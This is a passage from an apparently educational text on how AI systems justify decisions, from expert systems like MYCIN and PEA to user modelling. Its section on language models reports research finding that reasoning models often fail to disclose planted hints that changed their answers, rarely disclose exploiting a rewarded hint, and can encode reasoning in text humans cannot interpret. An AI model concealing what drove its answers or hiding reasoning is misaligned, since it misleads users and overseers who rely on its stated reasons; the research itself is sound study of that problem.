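The figures are invented, but *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a real case of the same pattern, in which models learned from hospital records that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The records were accurate. Hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment brought their risk below that of other patients. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home would have withheld the intensive care that had lowered these patients' risk.

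The attribution would help a physician catch this error because it shows the −5, but only a reader who already knows enough medicine would find that number suspicious. In Toulmin's terms, the attribution provides the grounds and the weight the model gave them, but the reader has to find the backing. MYCIN's explanations did much the same when they printed a rule with its certainty factor.

Most learned models are harder to describe, because the effect of one feature depends on the others. SHAP, a widely used method, handles this by revealing the features in different orders and averaging how much each one changes the output. The result depends on choices such as the starting point, and practical versions often estimate the average. A more accurate calculation would still not give a reason for the decision. Mueller and colleagues summarise an analysis by the computer scientist Ed Felten, who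 separates an algorithm's complexity from the problem of injustice. People may understand exactly how an algorithm works and still want to know how its decisions are consistent with a legal or moral code.

### Justifying the label on a photograph

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, brought the distinction between justifying a decision and reporting its cause into image recognition. Their system named the species of a bird in a photograph and wrote a sentence to support the name. In their example of a western grebe, an introspective explanation reports what happened in the network, such as a strong response from one of its filters, while a justification points to visible evidence that fits the label, such as the bird's red eyes. They chose justifications because these would be more useful to people who know little about computer vision.

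The sentence generator received the photograph and the predicted species. Its training rewarded it for describing the bird and for mentioning features that set the species apart. It could therefore mention the red eyes even if the classifier had not relied on them. In this respect the design resembles REX, with a learned generator in place of the hand-built store of causes.

The generator was also given the species, so it could predict what such a bird usually looks like without relying on the photograph, a weakness that REX's builders could have recognised. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018), from the same group, reported that such systems may mention features typical of the species but missing from the photograph, and added a component that checks each phrase against the image. The check makes the justification more accurate about the bird but does not show what the classifier used.

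### Testing the reasons that language models write

A language model can write its reasons before its answer, a practice called chain-of-thought. Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained to do this at length. Unlike REX's explanations, this written reasoning can affect the answer, because the model generates each piece of text from the text before it. The reasoning may be a partial record of how the model reached the answer, an argument for an answer it would have given anyway, or some of each. Readers cannot tell which from the text alone.

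Researchers test it by planting a hint:

1. They give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask the same question again with a hint that points to another option, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. If the answer changes to B, they conclude that the hint influenced it.
4. They check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. The method doesn't require looking inside the network, because the experimenters supplied one cause of the answer themselves. But it tests only that cause, so reasoning that mentions the professor could still be wrong about everything else. The test would also count an answer as influenced if it changed to B for an unrelated reason.

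Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied it to two reasoning models, using six kinds of hint on questions from MMLU, a broad academic test, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time in these tests, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates only modestly before they levelled off. When Chen and colleagues rewarded a model in training for exploiting hints, it disclosed doing so in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

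### Why the measured rates differ so much

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, all released by early 2026. He used 498 questions, 300 from MMLU and 198 from the hardest part of GPQA. The hints were of the same six kinds and always pointed to a wrong answer. This took 41,832 runs. Five of the six kinds were text, and these hints changed 10,276 answers. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of these cases, or 69.7%.

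| Planted hint | Answers changed | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4% |

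The sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, changed only 186 answers, and Young left it out of the comparison.

The models' reasoning acknowledged social pressure least often and rule-breaking most often. Cornish and Rogers, whom Young cites, found a sharper contrast. On 445 logical puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Reading a model's reasoning may therefore reveal more about misconduct than about ordinary influences, such as a user's stated opinion.

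The models' scores also varied widely, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained little of this variation. Two models with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) scored 56.3% and 81.0%, which suggests that training matters more.

These results are more favourable than those of Chen and colleagues, but the comparison is not straightforward. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in theirs. Young suggests three reasons for the difference: his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier test, and his criterion for acknowledging a hint was broader.

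The criterion makes a large difference even within Young's own data. For his main figures, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. A second method accepted any reasoning that matched a list of telltale phrases and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models. It gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint, it raised the rate from 53.9% to 97.3%, probably because the reasoning often mentioned the professor and then argued for the answer on other grounds. A user who reads such reasoning learns that the hint was there, but not that it changed the answer.

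Many users see only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. Young searched both for keywords and found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. He interprets the gap as systematic suppression. But the test only instructed models to select one answer, so a short reply might leave out the hint along with most of the other reasoning. In either case, a justification given with the answer is a poor guide to what influenced it.

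### Unfaithful or only incomplete?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests make written reasoning look less faithful than it is. A network's calculation involves a huge number of interacting quantities, so any account a few sentences long must leave most of them out. In their view, the tests wrongly count this incompleteness as unfaithfulness.

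They first ran a hint test on three small models and, like earlier researchers, found that it classed at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful. They then examined the unfaithful cases with other methods. When they replaced the reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. In those cases, the reasoning had contributed to the answer even though it omitted the hint. They also altered the model so that it unlearned a single step of the reasoning. For one of the models, unlearning one of the steps changed the answer in at least half of the cases where they could apply this method.

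They also asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. They generated 128 responses to each question, kept the *n* responses that switched to the hinted answer, and counted the *c* responses among them that acknowledged the hint. The chance of finding at least one acknowledgment among *k* responses is then

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With the professor hint, one model came close to 0.9 for *k* = 16, while the other two stayed below 0.5. For hints in the form of tags or black squares beside an option, extra responses made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness under the professor hint is incompleteness.

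The figure of 0.9 is possible even when few responses acknowledge the hint. Suppose all 128 responses switch to the hinted answer and 16 of them acknowledge the hint. The formula gives about 0.90 for *k* = 16, yet a user who reads one response has only a one in eight chance of learning about the professor. The measure shows that the model can produce a fuller account, which is useful to a researcher who can generate many responses, but most users read only one.

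Their last method, causal mediation analysis, separates a hint's direct influence on the answer from its influence through the written reasoning. Some of the influence passed through reasoning that never mentioned the hint. For instance, the professor's supposed opinion might lead the model to write mainly about facts that favour B, which then makes it more likely to answer B. The reasoning is then a real cause of the answer, but the user cannot tell from it that without the professor's opinion the model would have written about other facts and chosen another option.

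Zaman and Srivastava argue that omitting a hint does not prove written reasoning unfaithful, though they do not claim that all such reasoning is faithful. Their objection weakens the case for calling a text unfaithful because of one omission. But the stated reasons can still leave out an influence strong enough to change the answer, and this finding matters most to someone relying on that answer.

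Making the answer depend on the reasons is one way to get closer to a guarantee. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a program, and running the program produces the answer. The program is a faithful account of the calculation, much as MYCIN's rules were. The method works for problems that people can express in code, but it does not explain why the model chose that translation. No comparable method exists for open-ended questions.

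### Faithful, correct and convincing

A justification is correct if its statements are true and give good reason for the conclusion. Whether it is faithful and whether it convinces anyone are separate questions.

| Justification | Faithful? | Correct? | Likely to convince? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma lowered the risk score, so this patient can safely go home | Yes, about the score | No | Someone who knows little medicine |
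| RIETO supports a cutting speed with a textbook rule that the planner did not use | No | Yes, if the textbook is right | Most machinists |
| A model follows a hint to a wrong answer and supports it with arguments from chemistry | No | No | Anyone who cannot check the chemistry |
| A model reports that it chose B because a professor recommended it | Yes | No, B is wrong | Few people |

The last two cases could come from the same run of a hint test. Young's hints always pointed to a wrong answer, so the reasoning in those cases argued for a wrong answer. The unfaithful version may well be more persuasive, because it looks like an independent argument. Developers who train a model to write reasons that people find convincing could therefore unintentionally make its justifications less faithful. The effect of convincing explanations on users' decisions is a question for experiments.

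Whether a post hoc justification is deceptive depends largely on how the designer presents it. RIETO does not mislead a machinist who knows that it searches a library for arguments about a finished plan. The same text would be deceptive under the heading "How the system chose this speed". Readers can easily take a language model's reasoning as an account of how it chose its answer, because the reasoning appears first and often describes weighing options. Young also cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can encode reasoning in their text in a form that humans cannot interpret. The visible argument could then be fluent and relevant while the information that determined the answer was hidden in it.

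Arguments from authority raise a related problem, because the reader must accept a claim on the strength of its source. RIETO provides such arguments when the user asks "Source?". In a sample session, the user asks why a cutting tip should be size 15 and receives a recommendation for cuts of that kind. The user asks why the recommendation is valid, then where it comes from, and RIETO names a basic textbook on lathes. For knowledge from an expert, it gives the expert's name and the circumstances of the interview. Kühn and Birk defend such answers by arguing that human professionals use them in their own discussions.

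A named source is useful because the machinist can look it up and check whether it covers this metal and this machine. The planted professor has no name, has published nothing and gives no reason, yet this hint changed 2,034 answers in Young's test. A user could ask who the professor was if the reply showed that the model had relied on the hint, but would have no reason to ask if the reply gave only chemistry.

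## Fitting the justification to the question and the situation

A student asks whether to take discrete mathematics and data structures this semester. The right advice is yes, and McKeown, Wish and Matthews, in *Tailoring Explanations for the User*, give four justifications for it:

- **Requirements:** every later computer science course requires data structures, and students must take discrete mathematics alongside it.
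- **Normal progress:** students usually take both in the first semester of their second year.
- **Timetable:** neither course will be available in the spring.
- **Interest in artificial intelligence:** a student who takes data structures now can take the introductory AI course next semester.

All four can be true at once, but a student who hopes to specialise in AI learns little from the second, and one who only wants to graduate on time learns little from the fourth. A justification can be faithful and correct and still answer a question the user did not ask. The main difficulty in adapting justifications is inferring which question the user has, because users rarely state it explicitly.

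### Inferring a goal from earlier questions

McKeown and colleagues designed a student adviser that looks for the goal behind a series of questions. Suppose a student asks whether the natural language course is available next semester. Taking it could be a step towards specialising in AI or completing the required number of electives. The student then asks who teaches artificial intelligence. The program traces both questions upwards through its store of plans and picks the lowest goal they share, which is to specialise in AI. If the second question had been about operating systems, the shared goal would have been to complete the electives.

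When the student then asks about data structures, the program selects the facts that bear on the inferred goal and tries to prove from them that the course would help. The steps of this proof become the justification. In this design the goal affects the reasoning as well as the wording, so the justification is also a trace of that reasoning. The program applies some rules regardless of the goal, such as the rule against taking a course before its prerequisites.

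A wrong guess about the goal can make an answer irrelevant, so McKeown and colleagues distinguish goals that are definite, likely or plausible. A goal is definite if the student has stated it, and likely if several questions in a row suggest it. If a goal is only plausible, the program should give a neutral justification, for example that the course is the student's last requirement. They had not yet implemented the "likely" category, and the part that composes full explanations was also incomplete.

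Even a correct guess can leave out a useful reason. The student interested in AI hears how data structures leads to the AI course, but not that neither course will run in the spring, which may be the more urgent reason to enrol.

### Remembering what an explanation was for

In *Planning Text for Advisory Dialogues*, Moore and Paris print a conversation from a teaching assistant's office hours. A student cannot write a procedure in the programming language C that swaps two values. The assistant explains that he must pass the procedure the addresses of the two variables. The student asks "Why?", then "How come?", and then what "call-by-value" means, although she has just defined it in general terms. This time she gives an example. A variable V has the value 3, and a procedure copies the value and adds 1 to the copy, so V is still 3.

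The student's "How come?" makes sense only as a response to the sentence before it. The assistant also had to remember that she had already tried a general definition. Expert systems kept no such memory of their explanations. Moore and Swartout (1989), in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, described a system that did, and called it reactive because the user's feedback guides what it explains next. They built it for the EES framework. Paris follows it through a session with the Program Enhancement Advisor (PEA), which has just decided that a user should replace setq with setf:

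1. PEA posts a discourse goal, which is a state that the explanation should bring about in the user. Here the user should want to make the replacement.
2. A text planner searches its library for a strategy that can achieve this goal. It considers what the user knows, what PEA has already told the user, how specific each strategy is, and whether a strategy depends on an assumption about the user.
3. The chosen strategy divides the goal into an essential part, to recommend the change, and two optional parts, to persuade the user and to make sure the user can carry out the change. The planner leaves the optional parts for later.
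4. The planner keeps dividing goals until each is a single act, such as recommending or informing, which a text generator can put into English.
5. It stores the finished text plan, with the purpose of each part, the assumptions it made and the strategies it could have used instead.

PEA first shows the user only its recommendation to replace setq with setf. When the user types "why?", the planner adopts the goal of persuading the user. It searches the design history for goals that the replacement serves and finds six, ranging from applying this one change to improving the whole program. It can safely assume that the user shares two of them, because the user came to PEA to improve a program and chose maintainability. The planner picks maintainability, the more specific goal, to avoid explaining what the user already knows. PEA replies that it is trying to improve maintainability and that the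 replacement does this.

The user types "why?" again, which could now mean at least three things:

- Why does this replacement improve maintainability?
- Why use transformations of this kind to improve maintainability?
- Why improve maintainability at all?

MYCIN would have moved up to the next goal and answered the last of these. PEA's planner checks its stored text plan, finds that it last explained the replacement's effect on maintainability, and answers the first. Paris argues that most people would interpret the question the same way. The reply mentions generalized variables, so the user asks what they are, reads a definition and types "Huh?". The text plan records that the last reply was meant to teach a concept by defining it, so the planner tries examples instead, naming the two parts of a Lisp pair.

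Simpler text generators filled in schemas, standard patterns such as "recommend a change, then contrast the old function with the new one". A schema can produce the same sentences as PEA, but it does not record why each one is there. Moore and Paris point out that if the user doesn't understand one part, such a system can only restart the whole explanation with a different schema, whereas PEA can repair the part that failed.

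The session shows that a short record is enough to make sense of "why?" and "Huh?", but not how often the planner's interpretation would match what users meant. A user who had meant to ask why maintainability matters would have to ask again in fuller words. Other parts of conversation, such as interruptions, also needed further work. *Generating Interactive Explanations* (1991) describes a system that plans the dialogue separately from the content, so that a user can interrupt an explanation and the system can resume it afterwards.

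### Why this and not that?

PEA can also persuade by contrasting alternatives. Its knowledge base contains many differences between setq and setf, but the planner selects only the fact that setf works on more kinds of variable, because that difference is relevant to maintainability. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, use this example to show how a shared goal determines what an explanation includes.

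A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this and not that?". *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) cites the view that explanations typically involve such a comparison, even when the question does not state one. The paper compares contrastive explanation to an experiment, in which a scientist varies one thing and sees whether the result changes. To justify one option over another, a system needs a difference between them that matters to the user's goal, because reasons that support both equally do not justify choosing either one over the other.

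*Critiquing* (Gertner, 1994), a proposal for a system to advise trauma surgeons, includes a scenario that makes a good test. A patient with a gunshot wound in the abdomen is in shock and losing blood. An inexperienced surgeon plans to find the source of the bleeding with a CT scan and then operate. A senior colleague points out that an abdominal X-ray would give the same information faster, and suggests a chest X-ray as well. Suppose a program recommends the abdominal X-ray, and the surgeon might be comparing it with either a CT scan or an immediate operation.

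| | Abdominal X-ray | CT scan | Operating at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps find the bleeding before surgery | Yes | Yes | No |
| Delays surgery | A little | More | No |

The right answer to a surgeon who asks "why an X-ray?" depends on the alternative the surgeon has in mind. If it is a CT scan, the answer is that the X-ray is faster. If it is operating at once, the answer is that the X-ray will show where to look, although it takes time. For the chest X-ray, the alternative is to examine only the abdomen, and the answer is that the bullet may have travelled upwards.

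A program with no information about the alternative might reply that an X-ray helps find the source of the bleeding. This is true, and it may be why the program recommended the X-ray, but it gives the surgeon no reason to cancel the CT scan.

Decision analysis compares options by weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then recommends the option with the best weighted total. Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan (1988), in *A Methodology for Generating Computer-based Explanations of Decision-theoretic Advice*, noted that it was hard for programs to explain such advice without mathematical arguments, although human analysts could give intuitive explanations from the same decision trees. They developed a program to help close this gap. An earlier account of their scheme described verbal explanations of how one decision can outweigh another.

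### Comparing two stories

The same approach works for explaining a conclusion about what has happened. In *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, from around 1990, Henrion and Druzdzel asked people to think aloud about a man named Harry, who starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house. He may be getting a cold, or a cat may have set off an allergy. Participants often compared a few complete stories, such as "he has a cold and there is no cat", which Henrion and Druzdzel call scenarios. They built a program, QIQ, that explains probabilities by comparing the most likely scenarios.

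In their model a cold has a probability of 0.08 and a cat 0.1. A cat causes an allergy with probability 0.8, and a cold or an allergy causes sneezing with probability 0.9. Multiplying along each story gives its probability before anyone takes the sneezing as given:

- Cold, no cat, sneezing: 0.08 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.065
- No cold, cat, allergy, sneezing: 0.92 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.066

The probabilities of all the stories in which Harry sneezes add up to about 0.139. Dividing each story's probability by this total gives 0.47 for the first story and 0.48 for the second. The remaining stories, in which he has a cold and there is also a cat, add about 0.06, so the probability of a cold is 0.52.

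QIQ prints the two main stories and explains why they are about equally likely. Its explanation is that a cold is much less likely than no cold, *although* the absence of a cat is much more likely than its presence. The program puts differences that favour the more likely story after "because" and those that favour the other after "although". It leaves out small differences, since people find it easier to judge the differences between two stories than each story by itself.

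New evidence changes the comparison. If Harry notices small paw-prints, the probability of a cold in the model is about 0.27, since a cat now seems likely. If he then hears a small dog barking, the probability rises to 0.44. QIQ can explain the rise without numbers, as a chain of steps: barking is evidence of a dog, the dog helps to explain the paw-prints, a cat and therefore an allergy become less likely, and a cold becomes a better explanation of the sneezing. The chain is easier to follow but shows only the direction of the change, not its size.

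Henrion and Druzdzel recognise that selecting stories by probability alone risks leaving out important ones. In medicine, an unlikely story that ends in death may deserve a mention more than a likelier one with mild consequences. They suggest ranking stories by what is at stake as well as by probability.

A user may also have their own hypothesis. An annual report by Shortliffe describes NESTOR, a program for disorders that raise the level of calcium in the blood. It could criticise and compare hypotheses from its own search, the user, or both. If the physician supplies the rival hypothesis, the program does not have to infer it.

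### Criticizing the user's plan

Critiquing systems extend this idea to decisions. The user enters a plan, and the system comments on it instead of presenting its own plan first. The user's plan serves as the alternative in a contrastive explanation.

One of the earliest, ONCOCIN, started as an ordinary advisory program for cancer treatment. Because its users disliked having to justify overriding its advice, Langlotz and Shortliffe adapted it in 1983 to criticise physicians' plans. As Gertner describes the new version, ONCOCIN still works out a treatment but withholds it until the physician has entered one. It then compares the two plans step by step, lists the significant differences, and lets the physician choose which to have explained. The explanation is an English translation of the rule behind ONCOCIN's choice, and the physician can then ask about the facts that support it. Critiquing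 improved the choice of what to justify, but the justification was still a trace explanation.

Perry Miller's ATTENDING, the first program to be called a critiquing system, dealt with anaesthesia, where several plans may be acceptable. It discussed the risks of the physician's choices, suggested alternatives and confirmed decisions it found acceptable. Rankin calls assessing a plan on its merits analytic critiquing and comparing it with a standard plan differential critiquing. The two methods catch different mistakes. Any choice of anaesthetic drug carries some risk, so a program can usefully discuss the risks of the one chosen. But if the physician has left out an essential step, the plan contains nothing about it to assess, so only a comparison with a standard plan will reveal the omission.

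Gertner's own system, TraumaTIQ, has to work while the surgeon is treating a patient. It receives the surgeon's orders but not the reasons for them, so it must infer the goals behind them. A surgeon might order a CT scan to look for bleeding or to follow up on some other finding, and the system's criticism depends on which. It comments only on problems it classifies as significant, because a surgeon in an emergency has little time to read.

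In an evaluation of TraumAID 2.0, whose plans TraumaTIQ uses for comparison, expert judges rated the actual care unacceptable in 14 of 97 cases and the program's plans unacceptable in 4. Common faults in the actual care included risky tests without good reason, missing treatments and delays in urgent actions. These figures show that comparing surgeons' plans with the program's could produce useful criticism, but they do not show that surgeons would improve their plans after reading it.

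When a system comments only on problems, the surgeon may take its silence as approval, even though the plan may contain a mistake that the system shares or has no rule to detect. An ordinary justification at least gives the surgeon some reasoning to examine.

### Choosing the moment

*The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS* (Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence, 2006) describes three ways a system can offer explanations: when the user requests one, every time, or when the system judges that the user needs one. Waiting for a request is the simplest, and it lets users decide whether an answer is worth the effort of reading. But a user who has not noticed anything odd will not ask. The paper also lists three reasons for wanting an explanation: to resolve an apparent anomaly, to obtain missing knowledge for the task, and to learn for the future. A system that receives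 only a click on "Explain" cannot determine which reason applies.

Lim and Dey studied this need in context-aware systems, which act on information such as a user's location or activity. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, citing Lim and Dey's 2009 work, say that explanations are often unnecessary but become useful after a trigger, such as a surprise or a violated expectation. Few owners will want to know why their phone silenced itself in a cinema, but many will if it does so at home while they are waiting for a call.

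A study by Alam (2020) examined timing in medical diagnosis. Alam looked at the explanations that physicians give and found that they used different kinds at different points in a diagnosis. Alam also tested explanations with users of a simulated AI system whose diagnoses could be wrong or change along the way. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues report these results from the simulation:

- Explanations affected trust and satisfaction only at critical points, when the system was making errors or its diagnosis was changing.
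- Justifications of particular decisions raised satisfaction at the time, while explanations of how the system worked in general affected users' final judgements of how well they understood it.
- Written rationales did not raise satisfaction, even though physicians relied on rationales in their own explanations.

These results support saving explanations for moments of surprise, but they measure how users felt, not whether users judged the diagnosis correctly. An explanation that keeps users satisfied when the system is wrong may do harm. A useful explanation would help them notice the error.

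Patrick Brézillon argued in the 1990s for a wider view of context that includes the user's goals, expertise and environment, and described explanation as cooperative problem solving, in which the person and the system each contribute something the other lacks. In Gertner's scenario, for example, the surgeon knows why they ordered the CT scan, and the system knows that an X-ray would be faster. The best response to an ambiguous "why?" may therefore sometimes be to ask briefly what the user has in mind. Cooperation also means leaving out what the listener already understands. Mueller and colleagues note that explaining it may wrongly suggest that the listener has missed something.

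### Language models and the older requirements

In 1991 Moore and Paris set out requirements for an explanation facility. The table compares their reactive explainer with the general-purpose language models of 2025 and 2026 on five of them.

| Requirement | Reactive explainer | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity: the explanation reflects the system's actual knowledge and reasoning | Met, because the text comes from the knowledge behind the advice | Not guaranteed |
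| Responsiveness: the system answers follow-up questions and tries again after a failure | Met for the follow-ups that its heuristics cover | Largely met |
| Flexibility: the system has several ways to answer the same question | Met within its library of strategies | Met |
| Sensitivity: the answer suits the user's goals, the situation and the earlier conversation | Partly met | Partly met; the model can use what the conversation reveals |
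| Extensibility: builders can easily add new types of question | Met by adding strategies | Largely met without new strategies |

Language models improve on earlier systems mainly in conversation. A model composes each reply from the text of the conversation so far, so it can respond to "Huh?" with an example without a rule written for that purpose. It can compare an X-ray with a CT scan in one reply and with an immediate operation in the next. PEA could do this only where its builders had supplied the strategies and the knowledge.

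It has become harder to inspect how a system infers what the user is asking. PEA's text plan recorded its assumptions about the user's goals, so a developer could look up why it had interpreted "why?" in a certain way. A language model may guess as well or better, but it keeps no comparable record of its assumptions. Asking it to state its interpretation before answering lets the user correct a misunderstanding.

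Contrastive questions also raise a problem for language models. A user who asks "why not a CT scan?" may want a reason or may be hinting at a preferred answer. Such a question would not have changed PEA's recommendation, but Young's hint tests showed that hints can influence language models. A model might treat the question as a hint, switch to recommending the CT scan, and then justify the switch on medical grounds.

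A developer can reduce this risk by dividing the work. An expert system with a design record, or a decision analysis, would supply the recommendation and the reasons, and the language model would interpret the user's question and word the reply. The model's reply could still include the wrong reason or an invented one, but the developer could check it against the record.

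## Fitting the justification to what the user knows

A professor and a first-year student may ask a program the same question for the same purpose and still need different answers, because each already knows different reasons. To tell them apart, the program needs a user model, a stored estimate of what a user knows, wants and has already been told.

The simplest user model is a record of what the program has said so far. XPLAIN used one in a session that Swartout published in 1981. When the new Digitalis Advisor prompted for the patient's potassium level, the physician typed "why?" and received the full causal argument, which links both low potassium and digitalis to ventricular fibrillation. When the Advisor then prompted for calcium, the physician typed "why?" again, and XPLAIN gave an analogy with potassium instead of repeating the facts about fibrillation and digitalis. It replied only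 that high calcium also increases automaticity, and that the Advisor therefore reduces the dose, as it does for low potassium.

XPLAIN treated a fact as known once the physician had received it. That is reasonable a minute later. But a physician who had skimmed the first answer would learn from the second that calcium increases automaticity, but not why this is dangerous. XPLAIN's record of what the user knew also started out empty, so a cardiologist had to read the same first answer as a student.

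### Rating the concepts and the user

Wallis and Shortliffe (1981), in *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*, tried to fit explanations to what users already knew. MYCIN's users could set the level of detail by typing a number after WHY, but they seldom did, and Wallis and Shortliffe thought the system should choose the level itself.

Their prototype stores medical knowledge as concepts linked by causal rules. The builder rates each concept for both complexity and importance, because even a simple idea may be important enough to mention. Each rule also has a complexity rating and may carry a short text about the mechanism behind it. Two numbers describe the user. Expertise (*E*) runs from 1 to 10, and users enter it themselves. Detail (*D*) is an upper limit, which the program initially sets to *E* + 2 and raises by 2 each time the user asks for more detail.

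To explain a causal chain, the program always mentions the concepts at its two ends. It mentions a concept in between if

*E* ≤ complexity ≤ *D*, or importance ≥ *E* + 2.

The program leaves out concepts that are too simple or too complex for the user and closes the gaps with broader statements. If A leads to B and B leads to C, but B doesn't suit the user, the program states that A leads to C. When two suitable concepts are linked by a rule that is too complex for the user, the program adds the text about the mechanism.

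Wallis and Shortliffe's example is a chain from overactive parathyroid glands, which raise the level of calcium in the blood, to kidney stones. The middle of the chain includes cyclic AMP, a signalling molecule inside cells, and osteoclasts, the cells that break down bone. Complexity is 3 for high blood calcium, 7 for high urinary calcium, 8 for osteoclast activity and 9 for cyclic AMP. Bone breakdown is slightly less complex than osteoclast activity.

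| Step in the chain | Novice (*E* = 3, *D* = 5) | Intermediate (*E* = 6, *D* = 8) | Specialist (*E* = 8, *D* = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overactive parathyroid glands | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More cyclic AMP | – | – | Yes |
| More active osteoclasts | – | Yes | Yes |
| More bone breakdown | – | Yes | – |
| High calcium in the blood | Yes | Yes | – |
| High calcium in the urine | – | Yes | – |
| Kidney stones | Yes | Yes | Yes |

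The first two columns match dialogues that Wallis and Shortliffe print, and the third follows from their rule. The novice reads that overactive glands cause high blood calcium, which causes kidney stones. The intermediate user's expertise is above the level at which blood calcium needs a mention, but the explanation still includes it because its importance is 8. The specialist's explanation goes through cyclic AMP and osteoclasts, and shares no intermediate step with the novice's.

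All three answers are faithful, since the prototype reasons from these same rules. But the specialist's answer omits steps that the specialist is well placed to check. Wallis and Shortliffe mention that their chain is simplified: parathyroid hormone also makes the kidneys retain calcium, which works against the step from blood to urine. A specialist might object to that step if the answer showed it. Asking for more detail would not restore it, because this raises only the upper limit, so the specialist would have to claim to know less in order to see it.

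The prototype also treats reasoning from effect to cause differently from reasoning from cause to effect. Bilirubin is a product of broken-down red blood cells, and its presence in the fluid around a fetus suggests that the fetus's red cells are breaking down. When asked why, the prototype first describes how the bilirubin gets there, then lists other possible sources, such as the mother's blood entering the fluid after an injury. In Toulmin's terms, these other sources are rebuttals, which trace explanations did not supply.

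A single number for expertise is crude, since a kidney specialist may know little about bone cells. Wallis and Shortliffe suggested keeping separate estimates for different areas and correcting them whenever a user asked about something the program had assumed they knew, but they did not concentrate on this in the prototype. The ratings also burdened the builder, who had to supply two for every concept and another for every rule. A fixed rating may not be right for every question either. Biochemical detail is equally complex in hormone disorders and in glycogen storage diseases, but a reader needs it to understand the disease only in the second case.

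### Estimating knowledge from a conversation

Kass and Finin (1988), in *The Need for User Models in Generating Expert System Explanations*, set out three principles for a good explanation, each of which depends on something about the user:

- **Relevant:** it serves the user's wider goals as well as the immediate question, and leaves out whatever does not.
- **Convincing:** the argument is sound, and it starts from premises and uses forms of reasoning that the user accepts.
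- **Understandable:** it is short and well organized, uses familiar terms, and is of a kind that suits the user. They cite Paris's finding that encyclopedias for children tend to explain how a thing works, while those for adults describe its parts and properties.

A program could ask users what they know, but this takes time and people misjudge their own knowledge. It could also use stereotypes, a method Elaine Rich published in 1979. As Southwick describes it, the program uses a few known characteristics to pick a ready-made model that partly fits the user, then adjusts it. Kass and Finin call writing such models tedious and error-prone, and warn that it may take longer than building the knowledge base. Stereotypes also mislead in individual cases, as when a program using a model of "the nurse" explains the basics of digitalis to a nurse who has given it for twenty years.

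Kass and Finin's own program, GUMAC, builds its model of the user by following the consultation. They based its rules on transcripts of a Philadelphia radio programme on which callers asked for financial advice. The rules assume that users are cooperative, meaning that they say what they believe, keep to the point and give as much information as necessary.

- **Direct statement.** A user who mentions a $10,000 Treasury bill at 7½% knows what Treasury bills and interest rates are, though not necessarily everything about them.
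- **Relevance.** A user believes that an answer helps with the question. Someone who replies to a question about income with property tax payments therefore believes, wrongly, that the tax helps to determine income.
- **Sufficiency.** A user who leaves out a necessary fact may not know the current goal, may not see that the fact matters, may think the system can manage without it, or may be unable to supply it.
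- **Generalization.** A user who knows about savings accounts, checking accounts and certificates of deposit probably has the general idea of a bank security.

Kass and Finin apply the rules to two men with identical finances who want to invest $10,000. Asked about yearly income, one gives his salary, his wife's salary and their income from investments. The other gives only his salary, and the system has to ask whether he is married, whether his wife works and what she earns. The system advises both men to buy growth stocks, but GUMAC's models of them differ, and so should the justifications.

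The first man already knows how to work out what income he needs, so his explanation can start with the choice of investment. He can accept high risk, which rules out debt securities, and property is doing poorly, which leaves stocks. He has never used the term "debt securities", so the explanation gives the example of Treasury bills, which he did mention. The second man's explanation starts with the income he needs. He has no dependents and few loans, and his household income covers his obligations, so his investments do not need to pay him regularly.

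Kass and Finin wrote these explanations themselves, because GUMAC had no component for generating them, and they translated the users' sentences into its notation by hand. The example shows what a program could do with a good model of the user, but not how often the model would be good. An expert in a hurry who answers only what the system asks would look the same to it as the second man, and would get an unnecessary explanation of household budgets. Kass and Finin treat the inferences as defaults that later evidence can overturn, and recommend starting from a model of the average user instead of a blank one.

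### Working out which rules a student has used

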